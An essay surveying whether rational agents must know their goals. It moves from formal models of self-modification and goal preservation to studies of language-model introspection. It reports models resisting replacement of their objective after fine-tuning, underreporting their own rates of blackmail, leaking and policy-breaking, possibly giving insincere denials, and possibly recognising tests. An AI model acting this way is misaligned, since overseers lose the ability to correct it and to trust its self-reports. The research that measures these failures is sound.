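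Someone else in the thread argued that agents will learn their goals anyway. To predict the consequences of its actions, an agent has to model the world, including itself, and the simplest model of itself is likely to include its goals. This is plausible for many agents, but a chess program that modelled itself this way might wrongly conclude that it wants to get its queen out early, which is how Dennett's programmer described his rival's program.

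Some agents have goals that change over time. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, another forum thread, a commenter imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice will try to cure herself or chain the werewolf up. The two might also agree to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. To decide to chain the werewolf up, Alice only needs to predict that it will do things she would hate. A compromise seems to require knowing more, because it has to combine what each of them wants.

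### Three ways to value the future

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Everitt and colleagues put the argument about goals into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

In one version of their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will use at the next step. It can choose any utility function that gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a factor $\gamma$. Let $h_k$ be everything the agent has done and perceived up to step $k$. There are three ways it could value a plan at step $t$:

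- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every future step by its current utility function, so it maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)$. But it predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to its own program.
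- A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum as an ignorant one, but it correctly predicts how it will choose after any change.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well, which is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ in total. If it uses the bug, it will no longer care which moves it makes, and from the next step on it will earn only 0.1 per step by its original utility function. A realistic agent therefore values using the bug at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.5$.

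| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. An optimal move for a hedonistic agent is to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn itself into versions that also choose optimally by its original utility function.

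Even a realistic agent may make harmless changes to its utility function. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. The chess agent could also replace the goal of winning with a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever move its original self would have made and 0 to any other. It would play just as well, but if it then looked up its goal, it would find nothing about winning.

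### Knowing the utility function or only applying it

Everitt and colleagues conclude that, to preserve its goals, an agent must "know that it should judge the future by its current utility function". But their mathematics requires only that the agent apply this function, $u_t$, as Shannon's chess program applies its scoring formula. In their definition of a realistic agent, $u_t$ produces the scores. The agent's beliefs are probabilities for what it will perceive next, given what it has done and perceived so far, and none of them is about $u_t$. The agent's designers need to know that it should judge the future this way, but the agent could simply do so.

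A realistic agent does need to know how it will behave after a change. The chess agent has to predict that it would play badly after using the bug to see what is wrong with using it. The model supplies these predictions, and Everitt and colleagues say that an important next step is to let the agent learn them.

The agent could learn something about its goal from these predictions. Suppose it considers several possible successors and has an accurate description of what each one pursues. If it gives the highest score to the one that tries to win at chess, it can infer that it probably wants to win too. The robot that disliked smoking could identify its utility function in much the same way.

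The inference isn't always safe, because an agent sometimes has reason to want a successor with different goals. Omohundro mentions an agent in a conflict that adds a taste for costly retribution to its utility function and shows this to its opponent as a deterrent. It would prefer a vengeful successor without being vengeful itself. (The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that what an agent perceives doesn't depend on how it has modified itself.)

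### Copying a goal without reading it

One participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* described a system with a "black-box" checker. The rest of the system proposes an action, and the checker outputs yes or no, depending on whether the action would have a certain consequence. No other part of the system can access the checker's internals. Such a system could pass on its goal by copying the checker.

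Suppose the hospital robot has a sealed module of this kind that returns a penalty for any route. For a routine sample, the penalty is 1 point per minute plus the points for noise, but the robot has no beliefs about this. An engineer offers it a new planner, which can also find a route across the courtyard that takes 6 minutes and adds 2 points for noise. The engineer also offers a vendor's module that penalizes time but not noise.

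| Successor | Route for a routine sample | Cost according to the robot's module |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner, robot's module | Around the ward | 11 |
| New planner, robot's module | Across the courtyard | 8 |
| New planner, vendor's module | Through the ward | 14 |

The robot simulates each successor, running the successor's module whenever the successor would consult it and using the number it outputs. It then runs its own module on the route the successor takes. Based on the results, it picks the new planner and copies its own module into it. The robot is realistic in Everitt's sense, because it has anticipated the effects of the change and judged them by its current utility function, but it still doesn't know that it cares about time and noise.

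An agent that uses a module to score routes could choose between its old planner and a new one without running the module. The new planner compares every route that the old one did, and one more, so it can't choose a worse route, whatever the module measures. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, rewrites its code only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof that the new planner is at least as good needs no premises about what the agent values, because it works for any utility function.

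One objection is that the robot could easily find out its goal by querying its module for the penalties for one silent minute with a routine sample, one silent minute with an urgent sample, and one point of noise. But it doesn't know its goal until it makes those queries, and it has no reason to make them because the answers wouldn't help it choose a successor.

Another objection is that the robot must at least know that its goal is in the module. This would be true if it copied the module without testing the result. If the paperclip machine with the sign error copied its stored utility function into a successor that lacked the error, the successor would make as many paperclips as it could, the opposite of what the machine's choices bring about. But if the machine simulated the successor first, it would reject the successor, because the sign error would affect this choice too. It would protect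 its operative goal without knowing where that goal came from.

These agents are reflectively stable because they *would* keep their goals if they examined them, even if they never do. So reflective stability doesn't entail that an agent knows its goal, although the hospital robot does need to predict its successor's behaviour. If the robot copies its module, it may also know that its successor shares its goal without knowing what that goal is.

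*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) claims that a system with many copies will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of theirs. But a system that has checked that a copy is exact has little reason to trust the copy less than itself. In any case, a system can be confident that it will stay committed to its utility function without knowing what that function favours.

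Copying may still fail if the rest of the program changes. Suppose the new planner measures time in seconds. The copied module would then give 250 penalty points to going through the ward, 362 to crossing the courtyard and 601 to going around, so the successor would go through the ward. The robot can reject this successor without knowing its goal, because its own module gives that route 14 points. Knowing that one of the numbers its module receives is a time in minutes would help the robot fix the problem.

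Omohundro's warning about buried goals applies best to agents whose goals aren't in a separate module they could copy. Such an agent can still simulate possible successors and judge what they do, but only in a limited number of situations. A successor that does well in all of them might do something terrible in a situation the agent didn't test. If the agent could state its goal, it could check the successor's design against that statement as well.

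### Making the goal smaller

An agent may also be unable to keep an exact copy of its utility function. Omohundro grants that if the function takes up a lot of storage, the system might delete parts it doesn't expect to use, though he thinks this is unlikely. Deleting them requires little self-knowledge. If the hospital has demolished a ward, the robot can delete its scores for trips there without knowing whether they were high or low.

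Scores that are still in use are harder to shrink. Suppose the robot's module is a table that covers journeys of 0 to 99 minutes and noise levels of 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 penalty scores for routine samples alone. The successor has room for 100. The robot could keep every tenth time and every tenth noise level, and have the successor round each trip to the nearest entry. The route through the ward takes 4 minutes and makes 10 points of noise, which rounds to 0 minutes and 10 points. The route around it takes 10 minutes and makes 1 point of noise, which rounds to 10 minutes and 0 points. Both routes now have a penalty of 10, so the successor no longer has a reason to spare the patients the noise.

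The robot could do much better if it noticed that every entry in the table is a weighted sum of minutes and noise. Two weights would then replace all 10,000 entries without loss. To notice this, the robot has to study how its own scores vary, and once it has found the weights, it has an explicit statement of what it cares about. I think this is the best case for Omohundro's argument, because making the goal explicit allows it to survive. Even so, a statistical routine could find the weights and write them into the successor without giving the robot any beliefs about its goal.

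The smaller version doesn't have to be perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at every step but that otherwise chooses perfectly. By the correct utility function, it loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The result concerns agents that are slightly wrong about human values, but it also applies to a successor with a slightly inaccurate copy of its predecessor's utility function. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the successor loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and this limit doesn't grow over time. However, if each successor approximates the one before, the errors could add up. After fifty approximations, the error could be 0.5 per step and the limit would be 10, which guarantees nothing because the successor can't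 lose more than that anyway.

Knowing its goal perfectly isn't enough for an agent to preserve it either. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that have the right utility function but sometimes choose plans up to $\epsilon$ worse than the best one. If such an agent can modify itself, then by step $t$ it may be losing as much as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, until it has nothing left to lose. With the same numbers, the loss could reach about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. This is possible because the agent discounts the future so heavily that a total loss at step 67 counts as an error of less than 0.01 today. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly.

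### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model of the world may not include atoms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. A goal defined in the agent's old *ontology*, or model of what exists, may have no clear meaning in the new one. If the agent copies its evaluation module exactly, the module will still need information about atoms that the new model doesn't supply.

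De Blanc's proposal is to translate. He looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state $s'$ in the new model to a probability distribution over the states $s$ in the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s).$$

He chooses $\phi$ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible and both make the same predictions about what the agent will see.

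To test this, de Blanc imagines an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor, which it believes has four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a search program ten times to look for good maps between the old places and the new ones. The best map matched each end, and the place next to it, with its counterpart, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else stays at 0, which seems correct.

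The program found this map by comparing the two models, without using the agent's goal. An agent could therefore put a translator in front of its module and copy both into its successor without reading the module. De Blanc suggests that programmers might translate the utility function into every possible ontology before they turn the agent on. So a change of ontology doesn't by itself force an agent to learn its goal.

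But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it works only for a certain class of models and isn't computationally feasible for large ones. There might be no good map for the agent with the temperature goal.

Defining utility in terms of what the agent perceives avoids an ontological crisis, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's model changes. Everitt and colleagues define utility over histories of actions and perceptions, so the agents in their theorem never face such a crisis. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the signals an agent receives are only a proxy for those changes.

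Even an agent that knows its old goal perfectly may not know how to translate it. Suppose the agent in the corridor had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. In the corridor with four places, that place is one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the corridor with five, no place fits both descriptions. De Blanc's map gives the place one step from the left end a utility of 1 and the place two steps from the right end about 0.5, but the old utility function doesn't show that this is what the agent wanted.

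If the agent wanted to stand there for a reason, such as to reach a light switch, it could look for the switch, but it would need to know that reason. If it wanted to stand there as an end in itself, there may be no further fact to know, and it would have to decide what to want.

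## Whether language models with consistent preferences can report them

Most of the agents discussed so far exist only in thought experiments and mathematical models. Language models are real systems that make choices and answer questions about themselves, so researchers can check the answers against the choices. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually then train it to act as an assistant, as OpenAI did with the models behind ChatGPT.

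### How consistent are the preferences?

A model that chose at random would have no preferences to report. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

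They then looked for cycles like the one that let a supplier drain the drinks robot's budget. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples did.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the model's chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ should then be

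$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. Functions of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

Larger models also had more coherent preferences among gambles. Their utility for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of \$100, was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is good when there are many options, though a perfect maximiser would always name it.

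So the largest models are roughly coherent, at least when asked this way. Part of this consistency could come from averaging over the two orders. Suppose a model picks the parrot 95% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. The average is 65%, which counts as a mild preference for the parrot, even though the model usually picks the other option when the parrot comes second. Larger models' averaged answers were more decisive, so the order probably doesn't determine most of their choices. But a low rate of cycles among averaged answers doesn't rule out reversals of this kind.

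Larger changes in wording can drastically change what a model says about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would exploit the scoring rules of an exam. One of Google's Gemini models predicted 75% on average, but zero after they added a description of the test, which made clear that exploiting the rules meant picking a wrong answer for points. These answers are predictions, not preferences between outcomes, so they don't show that Mazeika and colleagues' results would change as much. But they are a reason to check that the same preferences appear under several quite different wordings before treating them as the model's own.

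Mazeika and colleagues found one result that resembles goal preservation. They described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to disfavour these reversals more strongly when the reversals were serious by the model's current utilities. Like the "realistic" agents in the last section, a model could do this just by applying its present ranking, without having any beliefs about that ranking.

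They also used the fitted utilities to work out how a model would trade one good against another. They asked about different numbers $N$ of the same good $X$ and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Two quantities of different goods are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The rate comes from many comparisons, so the model couldn't find it by recalling any one choice. The denial might be an honest mistake, or the model might only be repeating what assistants are supposed to say.

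### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Suppose a model accurately predicts that it would rarely abandon a correct answer just because a user disagreed. It might have learned this by examining itself or by reading that AI assistants rarely do so. In the second case, anyone who had read the same thing could have made the same prediction. To test for privileged access, researchers therefore compare a model's account of itself with an outsider's account based on the same information. If the model's account is no more accurate, the comparison provides no evidence of privileged access.

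In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were replying to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had proposed that a model introspects whenever it describes an internal state accurately and that state causes the description. Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person says "I have a fever", their fever caused an accurate report, but they didn't introspect.

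Their experiments concern another kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. A model judging another model's sentence was at least as accurate as the model that wrote it, and neither did better than chance.

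Results on whether models can report their temperature are weak evidence about whether they can report their goals. Software applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network can learn about it only from the text. A goal that steers a model's choices has to affect the scores themselves, so the network at least has something to detect.

Binder, Chua and colleagues had earlier reported a positive result in *Looking Inward* (2024). They *fine-tuned* models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to predict properties of their own answers without giving the answers. A model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. However, the model might have worked out its answer internally and then identified the property. A chess program could likewise predict its next move by calculating it, without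 knowing its goal.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a harder test, comparing each model with another that had almost the same knowledge. They asked 21 models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next. A model's real tendencies on these questions can be measured from the probability it gives to any string of words. The models' answers predicted their own probabilities no better than the similar models' answers did, so they failed this test of introspection.

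A model that fails such a test might still know a lot about itself. Shoemaker's George could learn what he believed from evidence available to everybody. So to find out whether an agent knows its goals, we need to ask both how accurate its reports are and whether it has a better source for them than we do.

### Reporting preferences that researchers instilled

A model's preferences and its reports of them are easier to study if researchers choose the preferences in advance. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of choices that were, for instance, risk-seeking or risk-averse, but the examples never described the choices in those terms. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, without showing them any examples, the models could say with significant accuracy which tendency they had.

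Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this from broad tendencies to exact numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, Plunkett and colleagues drew five weights $\omega_i$ at random between −100 and +100, and the character always chooses the option $o$ with the highest value of

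$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalised score on attribute $i$. This is a simple utility function. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing his tastes.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without mentioning the weights. They gave each model 5,000 new decisions and used its choices to estimate the weights it had learned. They also asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute, but in separate conversations, so it couldn't look back at its choices.

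In a second round of training, they showed the models correct reports of the weights for half of the characters, then tested the models on the other half. They also tested whether this training improved reports about characters the models had never seen, whose tastes the models had to come up with themselves. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

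| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in training and weights revealed by choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the revealed weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports and the revealed weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about unseen characters, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports about unseen characters, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

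Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the question about utility functions, because the experimenters know roughly what steers the model and the model can partly report it. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest such correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

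But the reports may not come from introspection, which Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth likes them. The original model is also a poor comparison for testing privileged access, because it had never seen Macbeth's choices. A different model that had studied the same 50 choices would be a fairer comparison. For the unseen characters, the model's preferences presumably came from general knowledge, which another model could have used to guess the weights.

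These preferences may also not be the model's own. It learned how to choose on behalf of a hundred characters, and it reported what each one cared about. An actor can explain what Macbeth wants without revealing his own wants, and the model's reports may likewise describe only the characters' preferences.

### Noticing an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) looked for introspection by altering a model's activations, the lists of numbers a network produces as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference represented the concept "all caps". Lindsey then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

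When Lindsey added the concept at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time. In the example with capital letters, the model said it noticed something before the concept had affected its text, so neither the model nor an outside reader could have inferred the injection from that text. This is better evidence of privileged access than the temperature experiments could have given.

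Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell what it had intended. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's answer where it made no sense, and when asked about it, Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude seems to have consulted its earlier internal state, but this led it to the wrong conclusion, since it hadn't chosen the word either time.

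Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable and that the models usually fail to show it. The models also added details that may have had no basis in their activations, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". And injecting a concept puts a model in a situation it would never normally face.

Even if models got much better at detecting injected concepts, they might not know their goals. An injected concept is present at a particular moment in a particular place in the network, whereas a goal might consist in how the network would respond to many situations, most of which it isn't processing at any given time.

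### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their tendencies across many situations. They compared nine models from six companies and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning before the answer, which makes twelve entries. They measured each model's behaviour in nine tests, which covered bias against demographic groups, lying under pressure, breaking a company's policy, blackmail and other behaviour, along with ordinary exam performance.

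In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a user then insisted that a different answer was right. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject and asked it to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, because if the model can predict its own behavior, it should predict higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often.

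They varied how much information the model had and also put similar questions to others. They averaged the results over all the tests and models they could score:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same measurements | 0.28 |
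| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 4 made more accurate predictions from a model's record than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at such predictions in general, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six of the models read each other's records. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than each other's.

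The gap between 0.35 and 0.24 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. An average of several predictions usually beats a single one because some of the errors cancel out, and it could do so even if each model had a little private knowledge of itself. A better test takes each model's predictions separately and compares how well they fit its own behaviour and that of other models. They correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the advantage from being the model in question was only 0.02. (The 0.27 is slightly higher than the 0.24 in the table, probably because this comparison skips cases where a model gave the same answer to everything.)

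This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing special for a model to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given noise in the measurements. The share specific to the model is then

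$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

For example, if $r_{\text{pool}}$ were 0.6 and $c$ were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. In the tests it ranged from about 4% for exam performance, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for breaking company policy. So on some tests there was a lot to know, though a model might not be able to report all of it.

The models may still have known a little about their own preferences. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated weakly with their own behaviour after controlling for other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions carefully rather than from self-knowledge.

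They found no significant improvement with scale. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.02 higher than the smaller ones when predicting their behaviour from a description. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, better exam performance correlated with better self-reports at 0.48, but with so few entries this could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.12$).

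### Why the fine-tuned models did better

Most of the positive results come from models that researchers had fine-tuned, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's main results are about models as companies release them. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, so perhaps models could learn to do so with training aimed at it. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models this way.

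First they repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, in which a model predicts a property of its answer to a single prompt. This raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, from 46% correct to 74% on prompts it hadn't trained on, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 43%. But its predictions of how it would behave across many situations hardly improved, with a correlation of 0.18 before the training and 0.19 after. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

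Next they trained each model directly on its own measured rates of behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of the same kind of rate for topics they hadn't trained on. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95. But the improvement didn't carry over consistently to the nine tests.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the behaviour in its training records better (0.95) than its new behaviour (0.85), so to some extent it was describing how it used to behave. Llama predicted its new behaviour better (0.93) than its old behaviour (0.74), even though its behaviour had changed the most. So retraining doesn't always make a model's self-description out of date, but checking this requires measuring its behaviour again.

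Self-reports can seem to improve partly because a model's behaviour has become easier to predict. On the test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22 after training on its own rates. But training had also made its behaviour more typical, and predictions based only on other models improved by 0.13. That leaves about 0.09 that could be self-knowledge. For Gemma, the remainder was 0.29.

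Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. A rate of behaviour across many situations depends on how the whole network would respond in them, so it isn't present in the activations on any single occasion. Training can therefore teach the model facts about its behaviour, as one might learn facts about a stranger, but what it learns won't generalise far beyond the topics covered.

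If this is right, it may also explain why Plunkett and colleagues had more success. A model choosing a condo for Macbeth has to apply some weight to ceiling height when it makes that choice. The weight might then be available to report, even though it also governs thousands of other choices. Training on reports carried over to new characters, but Plunkett and colleagues tested it only on choices of the same form. Reporting the weight of an attribute is also quite different from predicting how often one would lie under pressure. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and an agent might be able to report some of its goals but not others, depending on how the network implements them.

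### Descriptions that change the model

Making a report can also cause it to become true. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on answers to questions about what they are. In one version, the answers said that the model is its objective, whatever that objective may be. Hao and Ho removed anything that stated or implied a preference or an intention. The models trained on this version rejected a proposal to replace their objective 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. When asked what to carry over to a new deployment, they ranked their current objective first 46 points more often.

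The training answers described what the model is, and the model's preferences changed to fit the description. This is a little like McGeer's "maker's knowledge", where people make themselves fit what they say. It is also another reason to be cautious about accurate self-reports in fine-tuned models. If training on a description makes a model behave as described, the description may be accurate without the model having examined anything. Such a model could be wrong about a goal its training never described.

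These models also favoured keeping "their objective", although the training answers didn't specify one. The hospital robot could protect its goal by copying a sealed module, and a language model can apparently come to value its objective when the description of it is equally uninformative.

### What imperfect models can show about ideal ones

None of these models is ideally rational. Even the largest ones in Mazeika and colleagues' study had some cyclic preferences and often failed to pick the option with the highest fitted utility. So a model that doesn't know its goals isn't a counterexample to the claim that ideally rational agents must know theirs. Models that report their goals accurately wouldn't support the claim either, because their accuracy might come from training rather than coherence.

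The experiments bear more directly on the weaker claim that rational agents *tend* to know their goals. If this claim were true of language models, more coherent models should report their goals more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more consistent with scale, but Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-prediction. These results count somewhat against the weaker claim. However, the two studies used different models, and Blandfort and Pawar's interval does not rule out an improvement. Their models also predicted how often they would give in to users, which is not exactly a goal.

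Plunkett and colleagues found in a single pair of models that a second round of training, which contained reports but no choices, raised the correlation between reported and revealed weights by at least 0.2. So a model's reports can become much more accurate without further training in how to choose. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. In both cases, the quality of the reports depended on training that was not aimed at making preferences more coherent.

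A direct test would be to give many models the same known weights, measure how coherently each one then chooses, and see whether the more coherent models report their weights more accurately. If they did, researchers would still need to check that general ability didn't explain the difference, since a more capable model might both choose more coherently and report its weights more accurately.

### What a denial is worth

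Developers would like to ask a capable model whether it has a dangerous goal. The value of a sincere "no" depends on how likely the model would be to say no if it had the goal.

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful goal. Models without the goal deny having it 99% of the time, and models with it deny it 90% of the time because they are unaware of it. (These figures are invented.) If the model denies it, the probability that it has the goal is

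$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 18.5\%,$$

so the denial has told us almost nothing. If models with the goal denied it only 10% of the time, the same denial would have reduced the probability to about 2.5%.

An admission would be more informative. With the first set of figures, it would raise the probability from 20% to about 71%, because models without the goal hardly ever report having it. This assumes that nobody has pressed the model to admit the goal. When Blandfort and Pawar used prompts that nudged models away from answering zero, the resulting admissions made the predictions less accurate.

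Their other results suggest that real models are closer to the first set of figures. When asked whether they would use forbidden tools under pressure, models gave the same denial for every situation, including models that sometimes used the tools. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die, the models that sometimes did such things underestimated their rates by 33 percentage points on average, even after seeing the full scenario. The error was 18 points when the question was about AI agents in general, so asking about "you" made the answers more flattering but not more accurate.

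Some of these denials may be insincere, since a model might know what it would do but have learned not to say so. To reduce the pressure to deny, Blandfort and Pawar gave some of the models a list of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, so the models didn't have to admit to any particular one. Comparing the totals for lists with and without a given behaviour would have revealed any hidden knowledge, but the resulting predictions had zero correlation with what the models did. This makes it more likely that the models didn't know, although Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

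Consistency is also not a good reason to trust a model's reports about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's models gave very similar predictions when asked again, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95, but the predictions were still poor. Consistent choices don't guarantee accurate reports either. A model could rank every outcome without cycles and still describe itself using what it has read about AI assistants, and having a consistent ranking would not make that description accurate.

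The more coherent a model's preferences are, the better a fitted utility function predicts its next choice, so an observer can learn more from watching the model than from asking it. But this works only if the model chooses the same way when nobody is testing it. In the blackmail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action, but Blandfort and Pawar couldn't tell whether the models would really behave this way or had recognised the scenarios as tests.
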